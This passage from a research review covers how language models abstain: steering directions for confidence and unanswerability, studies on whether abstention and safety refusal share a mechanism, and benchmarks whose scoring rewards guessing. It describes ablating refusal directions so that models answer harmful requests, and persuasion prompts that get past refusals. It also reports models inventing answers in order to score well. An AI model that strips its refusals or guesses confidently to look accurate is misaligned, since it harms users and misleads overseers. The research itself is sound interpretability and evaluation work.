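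For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B because steering requires access to a model's hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for 25 high-confidence questions and for 25 low-confidence questions, then used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The added vectors were at most 6% of the size of the hidden state, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used on Gemma 2.

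The vector clearly affects abstention, but it probably captures readiness to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers defined high and low confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstention option. They estimate that 67% of the steering effect came from a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift has the same problem because it also includes the probability of abstaining.

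Steering also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It raised the share of questions answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

In a separate pass, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in words. These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, but they further improved predictions of abstention in all four models tested. Gemma's hidden state just before the answer contained information about both measures.

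In the fourth phase, the models abstained more when told to use a higher confidence threshold, but they followed the thresholds only loosely. When GPT-4o was told to answer if its confidence was above 46%, it still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence. Gemma rarely abstained with the original instructions, so the researchers wrote 20 alternatives and used the one that worked best at a threshold of 100%.

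### A direction for unanswerable questions

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) looked for a single direction in a model's hidden states that shows whether a passage answers a question. At each layer and several token positions, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They then added each of these vectors to the hidden state and kept the one that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they measured how far its hidden state lay along that direction and applied a threshold.

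The next table compares this classifier with Llama 3 8B prompted to abstain if the passage lacked the answer. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, so a method can't do well by calling everything unanswerable.

| Questions | Unanswerable ones the model declined | Unanswerable ones the direction detected | Macro F1: model | Macro F1: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
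| SQuAD 2.0 | 57.3% | 80.3% | 75.9 | 82.7 |
| RepLiQA (invented documents) | 41.9% | 96.1% | 68.1 | 96.4 |
| Natural Questions | 63.7% | 80.0% | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| MuSiQue | 89.1% | 77.8% | 69.6 | 77.1 |

On RepLiQA, the hidden states contained far more information about whether a question was answerable than the replies reflected. But on Natural Questions and MuSiQue, Gemma 3 12B's own decisions scored slightly higher than the hidden-state direction.

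An ordinary classifier trained on the hidden states did better than the direction on its own set of questions, but on new sets the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the direction. When Lavi and colleagues reset the direction's threshold for each new set, its macro F1 was only 2.6 points lower than that of a direction derived from that set. The direction transferred less well to questions with false premises, where its F1 score was about 60.

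A property can be readable from a model's hidden states without the model using it. Lavi and colleagues chose their direction by its effect on the model's output, and steering along it changed complete replies as well as the first token. At the highest steering strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Adding the direction to every question therefore makes a model abstain more without making it more selective. When steered equally strongly in the opposite direction, the models still abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions but only 2.0% of answerable ones, so some information about answerability must have reached the output by another route.

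## Whether refusing harm and admitting ignorance share a mechanism

Before Lavi and colleagues used a single direction to control how readily a model answers, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had shown that one direction largely governs whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Because abstentions and refusals often sound alike, several groups have since asked whether the same parts of the model produce both. The answer matters for training because making a model more likely to answer trivia questions might also make it more likely to help with a crime.

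Declining takes at least two steps. The model has to detect a reason to decline, such as an unfamiliar name or a harmful purpose, and that signal then has to change the output. If abstention and refusal shared both steps, they would be one mechanism, and any internal change that weakened one would weaken the other about equally. If researchers could weaken each without affecting the other, they would be two mechanisms. They might also have separate detectors that feed a common stage, in which case the effect of a change would depend on where in the model researchers made it.

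### Computing and comparing directions

The groups that compare the two behaviours compute directions much as Lavi and colleagues did, by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of prompts from the average for another. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example:

| Behaviour | Average when the model should decline | Average when it should answer | Direction |
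|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Abstention | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$\cos = \frac{3 \cdot 3 + (-1) \cdot 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.8$$

Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here both behaviours raise the first number equally, but one raises the second and the other lowers it.

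The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful requests are also longer than the harmless ones, or mostly about crime, the "refusal direction" will partly be a direction for length or crime. Researchers therefore also test what the direction does, for example by comparing the effect of steering the model along it with that of steering along a random direction of the same size, or by training a probe on one set of prompts and testing it on another.

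### Matched sets of four prompts

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove unwanted differences between prompts by matching them. They built 213 sets of four prompts on 20 topics, including personal data, forged documents and academic cheating. The table shows an example from their instructions to the language model that wrote the controls. Every prompt in the example begins "How can I find the phone number for".

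| Type | Rest of the prompt | The model should |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the character Zane Carter from the novel *The Lost City* | abstain |
| Knowledge control | the Library of Congress | answer |
| Safety | Sarah Johnson, who lives in my apartment building | refuse |
| Safety control | my apartment building's management office | answer |

The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they fine-tuned to abstain and to refuse. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models declined the ones they were meant to decline and answered the rest. The abstention direction is the average difference between the knowledge prompts and their controls, and the refusal direction is the corresponding difference for the safety prompts. They also trained a probe on each type of prompt and tested it on the other, where chance accuracy was 50%.

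| Model | Cosine of the two directions | Safety probe on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 84.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.75 | 85.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.75 | 84.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 85.9% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.70 | 86.3% | 59.5% |

The cosines are high, but each comes from the layer where the two directions were most alike, a quarter to halfway through the model. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results, and so did 125 further sets of prompts based on XSTest.

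Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, which lies along the line halfway between the two, and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, which they take as a sign that it dominates. But these lengths follow from the cosines, so they add no evidence, and even two perpendicular directions would have shared parts of length 0.71. Their probe test is more informative. A probe could almost perfectly tell prompts the models declined from prompts they answered, but a probe trained to tell the two reasons for declining apart did only slightly better than chance.

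The example shows a weakness in the matching. In both pairs, the prompt the model should decline asks about a person and the control asks about an institution. Some of the similarity between the directions could come from that difference, or from a model treating a request for Zane Carter's number as an invasion of privacy. Son and colleagues ruled out shared sentence templates as the explanation, but their check doesn't cover the difference between person and institution that both pairs share.

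### Committing first and specifying later

The safety probe worked about as well on knowledge prompts as on new safety prompts. The knowledge probe was right on about 95% of knowledge prompts but close to chance on safety prompts. Son and colleagues conclude that refusal relies mostly on a shared signal to decline, while abstention depends more on a separate judgment about whether the question has an answer.

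A simpler explanation is that a probe learns whichever cue best separates its training prompts, which for the knowledge prompts is probably the presence of invented names. Safety prompts contain no invented names, so a probe that relies on them would fail there even if both behaviours used the same mechanism. Each probe also kept its original threshold on the new prompts, so some of the errors may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a bad ranking.

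One proposal is that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. Part of the evidence comes from translating the directions into token scores at the final layer. The shared direction raises the scores of tokens such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the abstention and refusal directions separates "based" and "presently", which suit an abstention, from "illegal" and "privacy", which suit a refusal. Steering along the part specific to abstention or refusal also changed the reason the model gave.

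The other evidence is that the signal specific to abstention stays near zero through most of the model and appears only in the last few layers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Son and colleagues defined that signal by the contrast between abstention and refusal at the last layer, so the two had to differ there. Other reference layers gave a similar pattern, but hidden states also tend to grow in magnitude in later layers, which makes any difference between them look larger.

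Commit-then-specify plausibly explains how the model words its reply, but it can't fully explain the decision to decline, because the model has to detect something wrong with the prompt before it can commit.

### The order of training

Son and colleagues tuned the models to compare training orders. For abstention, they used CRaFT, which filters "I don't know" examples by what the model can learn. For refusal, they used the FalseReject dataset, which is used to train models to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

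| Training | Trivia right | Trivia wrong | Trivia declined | Safe XSTest questions refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% | 62.9% |
| Knowledge only | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% | 65.5% |
| Safety only | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 12.4% | 57.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 15.2% | 61.8% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 74.8% | 46.6% |
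| Both together | 37.9% | 14.2% | 47.9% | 16.0% | 55.4% |

Training on knowledge first and safety second worked best in all three model families. A likely reason is that knowledge training makes the model decline safe questions, which the FalseReject data can correct only if they come afterward. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because safety training alone barely reduced its refusals of safe questions.

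The rows for a single kind of training also provide evidence about the mechanism that doesn't depend on cosines. Knowledge training more than doubled the refusals of safe XSTest questions. Safety training nearly doubled the share of trivia questions that the model declined, and the share it answered correctly fell by almost as much. Each kind of training therefore affected the other behaviour, as expected if the two behaviours share a mechanism. However, fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights, and the lower MMLU score after safety training suggests some general damage.

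The opposite order produced more refusals of harmful requests, 95% against 69%, but those figures are hard to trust. In the same test, the original Llama refused only 21%. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, refused nearly all requests from the same collection in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

### Ambiguity as a third reason

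Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. They built pairs of prompts by changing one or two phrases in a template:

| Type | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
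| Safety | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. |

Earlier work on refusal usually took harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated collections. To find out how much this matters, Itai and colleagues computed directions from 64 matched pairs and from 64 unmatched pairs, and used them to steer Qwen3 4B. The directions from matched pairs were more effective at both increasing and reducing all three kinds of declining. This suggests that matching removes differences in topic and style that are unrelated to declining. The comparison somewhat favours matched pairs, because the researchers made the test prompts in the same way as those pairs.

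Steering one type of abstention also affected others. For example, Qwen normally says it doesn't recall Susie Trenton, a character who doesn't exist. When the researchers steered it away from safety refusal, it made up an actress who had played her. The knowledge and safety directions each affected both other types, but the ambiguity direction affected only knowledge abstention. If all three types used one mechanism, steering against ambiguity abstention should have weakened safety refusal too.

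Despite these shared effects, the directions were not very similar. The cosine was 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions, 0.16 between knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between safety and ambiguity.

### Why the cosines disagree

A cosine of 0.19 is far below the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found, and results from other studies also vary. *Two Refusals or One* (Aaliyan, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.05 across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a maximum of 0.18. Lim and colleagues compared the refusal direction with one computed from three kinds of unanswerable question and found cosines of 0.25 to 0.68, depending on the model.

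| Study | Models | Prompts for the two behaviours | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Six, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Same topics and templates | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three, 8 to 12 billion | Unrelated collections | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Matched within each type only | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | Contrasting pairs | 0.05 on average |

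The two directions had a cosine of 0.71 in Son and colleagues' study and 0.12 in Aaliyan's, both measured in Gemma 2 9B, so differences between models can't explain the gap. The choice of layer accounts for some of it, and the prompts probably account for much of the rest. When the prompts for both behaviours use the same topics and templates, the two subtractions have more in common, including features unrelated to declining. Using different topics adds unrelated differences that make the directions look less alike.

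It is also unclear how high a cosine must be to exceed chance. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so even 0.19 would be high if hidden states varied equally in every dimension. But *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that hidden states at the end of the prompt vary as if they had only about 9 to 15 dimensions. In three models, random directions with the same pattern of variation reached cosines of at least 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model, about one time in twenty. If this holds for the other studies, Son and colleagues' cosines are still clearly above chance, but most of the others may not be.

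### What happens to one when the other changes

Interventions are a better test than cosine similarities, but their results also conflict. When Aaliyan reduced Llama 3.1 8B's safety refusals from 98% to 16% of harmful requests, abstention stayed about the same, going from 82% to 88%. That suggests separate mechanisms. However, Aaliyan's attempt to weaken abstention in the same way had little effect on abstention, so it couldn't show whether weakening abstention also weakens refusal.

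When Lim and colleagues weakened abstention, all three models also began to answer many harmful requests that they normally refused, even though the researchers had computed the abstention direction only from harmless questions. A random direction of the same size had almost no such effect. Removing the overlap between the abstention and refusal directions reduced the problem in two models but didn't eliminate it, and made no detectable difference in Llama. Two directions can therefore look fairly distinct and still affect the same behaviour. A developer who edits a model to make it abstain less should recheck its safety afterwards.

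The abstention and refusal directions did produce clearly different wording. Lim and colleagues asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. It replied that there was no record of such a person when steered towards abstention, and that it couldn't provide information on that when steered towards refusal. Across the models, 87 to 96% of the replies produced by the abstention direction cited missing information or a false premise, and at least 96% of those produced by the refusal direction cited safety.

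Abstention may not be a single mechanism either. Lim and colleagues studied three kinds of unanswerable question: questions that lacked evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. The cosines between the directions for these three kinds were only 0.24 to 0.57, so the directions were no more alike than those for abstention and refusal. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that, in five models, a model's confidence in its answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but barely distinguished wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. Detecting the unanswerable questions required a different signal.

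### Recognising harm without refusing

Safety refusal also seems to have parts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They focused on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

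When the model accepted a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request resembled its state for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembled the state for other accepted requests. The model had apparently detected the harm but did not refuse. A filter based on the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of a set of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%.

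To test whether the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction left it at "No", which they interpret as a sign that the model's judgment of harm had not changed.

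But "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might just make that word more likely. A reader raised a similar point on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers had posted *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by producing tokens associated with refusal. The result for the harm direction is better evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal.

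The refusal step may respond to different things in different models. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that differed morally and copied part of the hidden state from one to the other. In OLMo 3 7B, copying 16 directions of moral content instead of 3 raised the effect on the model's moral judgment from 46% to 66% of its full size. The effect on refusal stayed at about a quarter of its full size, roughly what the harm direction produced alone. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, the broader moral content affected refusal as much as judgment. The OLMo result rests on only 42 pairs, so the gap between judgment and refusal could be due to chance.

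### Different directions, similar refusal rates

Joad and colleagues computed directions for declining 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that treat it as a person. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. They then steered three models along each direction and tested them on the same 200 prompts, 100 that the models should decline and 100 that they should answer. They chose the prompts so that, before steering, the models declined half of each group. The table shows five of the directions.

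| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B: should decline / should answer | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

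The style of refusal varied with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced statements about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act like a single control for whether the model declines, and differ mainly in how it declines.

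The rates are similar partly because the steering was strong. A model that declines almost everything will have much the same rates whichever direction caused it. The last row is an exception, since the direction for incomplete requests had no effect in Qwen and little in Llama.

Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that were active in many kinds of declining, plus a long tail specific to one or a few. When they suppressed the safety direction, the models stopped most safety refusals but still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate or beyond their abilities, or that treated them as people. Some of the mechanism for declining must therefore lie outside the safety direction. As Itai and colleagues point out, none of the 11 kinds isolates missing knowledge, so the study supports a shared core for declining in general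 but provides less evidence about ignorance.

### What would settle the question

Separate detectors that feed a partly shared stage would explain most of these findings. Harm, unfamiliar names and ambiguity produce different signals, yet interventions on one kind of declining often affect another. Aaliyan's result is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation, because weakening a shared stage should have reduced abstention as well. The intervention may have acted mainly on the part specific to safety.

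The shared stage could also reflect only the similar wording of abstentions and refusals. Both tend to begin with words like "I'm sorry" or "I can't", which would give them something in common near the output. The high cosines in the early and middle layers count against this explanation, but a model that begins abstentions and refusals with different special tokens, as in *Refusal Tokens*, would provide a cleaner test. Another test would be to measure how the components of the Commit-Abstain Circuit respond to harmful requests, since Nguyen and colleagues located them without using any.

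The prompts also need to be more realistic. In the matched sets, the model is nearly always ignorant because the person, book or company doesn't exist. A real fact that the model never learned, such as Christoph Schlingensief's occupation, may produce a different signal. Son and colleagues also discarded 56 of their last 269 sets because at least one model didn't respond as intended, which removed the borderline cases. Many real requests give a model more than one reason to decline. If someone asks for the lethal dose of an obscure drug, the model may not know the answer and may also have been trained not to give it.

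All of these experiments used open models with 2 to 20 billion parameters, mostly in single exchanges. Larger models might separate the reasons for declining more clearly, and a model that reasons before it replies can evaluate several of them before answering. Itai and colleagues found nearly the same effects in Qwen3 4B with and without reasoning, but this result comes from one small model.

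## Scoring models that may decline

Developers choose between versions of a model by comparing test scores. If a test marks "I don't know" as wrong, a version that guesses will look better than one that abstains, whatever mechanism it uses to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that this is a large part of why chat models still invent facts. In November 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. All three gave confident wrong answers, including a mathematical method and an investment fund.

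### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It does not penalize errors, so by the threshold rule guessing is a better strategy than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any test that gives 1 point for a correct reply and 0 for everything else, whatever the model believes about the answer.

They then checked ten widely used tests from four leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, for example, where models repair faults in real software, a wrong repair scores the same as a reply that the model isn't sure how to fix the problem. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may beat an honest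 "I don't know".

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that accuracy can leave out much about a model's behavior. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it, first without explaining the scoring and then with instructions to guess if unsure because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Scoring stated? | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
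| GPT-5-mini | no | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | no | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the statement, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions. It scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.08 points. With the statement, GPT-5-mini answers nearly every question and becomes the more accurate model, so o4-mini's earlier advantage came from guessing rather than from knowing more.

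GPT-5-mini's abstentions were also fairly well chosen. When it guessed on another 62 questions per 100, it got only 9% of them right, compared with 43% of the questions it had answered before. But even the cautious version gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so with a penalty of 1 point per error, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

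Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model invents facts even before any test influences it. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. They assume this text contains no errors and may include examples of abstaining.

The argument starts from a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do this, if imperfectly, by accepting a statement when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose a model has never read a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the proof's cut-off of one divided by the number of wrong answers, here 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the true one. In a test where half the statements are true, its error rate is 50%. The proof shows that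 the error rate when *generating* is at least about twice the rate when *classifying*, so here it must be close to 100%. This matches the actual rate, since a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the difficulty of the classification task depends on how often each fact appears in training. Let $s$ be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is at least

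$$s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text. Suppose 20% of a billion examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else. The second and third terms are then about half a percentage point each, and a well-calibrated model must get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong. With a million examples, the third term grows to 12 points and the lower bound drops to about 8%, so the bound is most informative for large training sets.

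Facts that appear only once in a sample help estimate how much the sample is missing. By Alan Turing's estimate, if 20% of the items in a sample occur exactly once, the next item has about a 20% chance of being one not yet seen. So if many obscure people's birthdays appear in only one obituary each, this suggests that many other birthdays are missing altogether. Capitals of countries appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

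The bound doesn't make invented facts unavoidable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes an error. This is consistent with the bound because the model's $\delta$ is very large, since training text usually gives an answer after a question and this model never does. But pretraining reduces $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is above zero, the model could lower its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that abstains whenever it should is therefore poorly calibrated in this sense, and its abstention has to come from later training. If developers judge that training by accuracy, they will tend to undo the abstention.

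The bound also does not cover every fabrication. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases do.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalising errors is an old remedy, but the prompt usually doesn't state the penalty. The model can't distinguish a quiz question, where a guess is harmless, from an engineer's question about the load limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question. For example, the prompt may say that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

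They want developers to add such rules to the tests that already dominate leaderboards instead of writing more tests of how often models invent facts. Even a good new test has little influence if models lose points for abstaining on all the others.

To see what open rubrics change, they tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows each model's points per 100 questions, first without the safeguard and then with it.

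| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 61 | 43 / 52 | 71 / 73 | 46 / 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 42 | 5 / 28 | 50 / 51 | 18 / 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 36 | 2 / 21 | 49 / 51 | 22 / 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 34 | 7 / 14 | 46 / 47 | 14 / 17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. But it also reduces the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard improves every model's results in the other three columns.

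The second column shows that a penalty alone reverses the verdict on the safeguard, even if the model isn't told about it. Stating the rule raised the scores of all four models at a penalty of 1, most of all Grok 4's, from 2 to 22. It also lets a cautious model give correct answers it would otherwise withhold. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered by default and gained 9 points when told to guess.

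The result for a stated penalty of 0 is less informative. The model is told never to abstain in that case, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the safeguard with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. Choosing between two attempts should beat making one attempt on almost any test. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra computation, although the safeguard calls the model three times per question.

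They repeated the test with stated penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. The negative scores at a penalty of 3 mean that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although the models had been told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure. They still responded to the penalties better than the leading models Mohamadi and colleagues tested, which hardly abstained when the prompt stated a penalty.

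Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. Good performance under open rubrics shows that a model can adjust its caution when the prompt states the stakes, but not that it can infer them from an ordinary request, such as a question about a child's dose of medicine.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention more broadly. It combines 20 datasets, totalling more than 35,000 questions, and sorts the reasons for abstaining into six kinds. The examples below are invented.

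| Kind | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | How many people will live on Mars in 2150? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon world record? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is it wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings? |
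| Underspecified context | The facts given are incomplete | Ana reads 20 pages a day. When will she finish her book? |
| Underspecified intent | The request has several meanings | How far is Springfield from here? |

Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the maths and science questions by taking problems from existing tests and deleting everything before the final question. They then mixed these with the intact originals.

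The two main scores are *recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and *precision*, the share of its abstentions that were called for. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and on 10 of 100 answerable ones. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 60 out of 70, or 86%. If there were 900 answerable questions instead of 100, which is closer to the mix in ordinary use, the same abstention rates would produce 90 needless abstentions and 60 correct ones, and precision would fall to 40%. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because precision was generally high, but that finding depends on the mix of questions in the test.

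Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a dataset of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall, and Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion did as well as the best commercial models in the test.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on maths and science questions, where they were more accurate. The reasoning models often wrote that information was missing, then made up a value and gave a definite answer, as Qwen3 4B did on the payphone problem.

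When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning tokens from 512 to 4,096 for one of the models, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the test's limit of about 4,000 tokens, after which the system forced an answer, may not be why models guessed instead of abstaining. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reward is a more likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with incomplete context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct results, reduced abstention. TruthRL's comparison runs support this explanation, since rewarding only correct answers almost eliminated abstention.

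A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. So the models could recognise many of the questions they should abstain on, but didn't do so by default.

The test used models from 2024 and early 2025. Its findings about size and reasoning may not hold for current models, and developers have since trained some of these directly on abstention.

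### The hallucination rate

Figures for current models come mainly from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software. When the company launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In October 2026, the company released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

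Besides accuracy, the company publishes two figures for each model. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is the usual score with a penalty of 1. The other is the *hallucination rate*, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. On those questions, the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It does not measure the share of all its answers that are wrong.

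The next table gives rates from late 2026. Artificial Analysis published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra with *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Effort is a setting for how much computation a model may spend on each question.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
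|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

Developers of leading models have made different choices about guessing. But the table doesn't rank the models by reliability, because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the current version, yet its hallucination rate is nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. At maximum effort, it has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its replies are wrong and 9% are abstentions or partial answers. That makes its hallucination rate 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

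A model can even get a worse rate by learning more. In this invented case, a new version learns the answers to 30 questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
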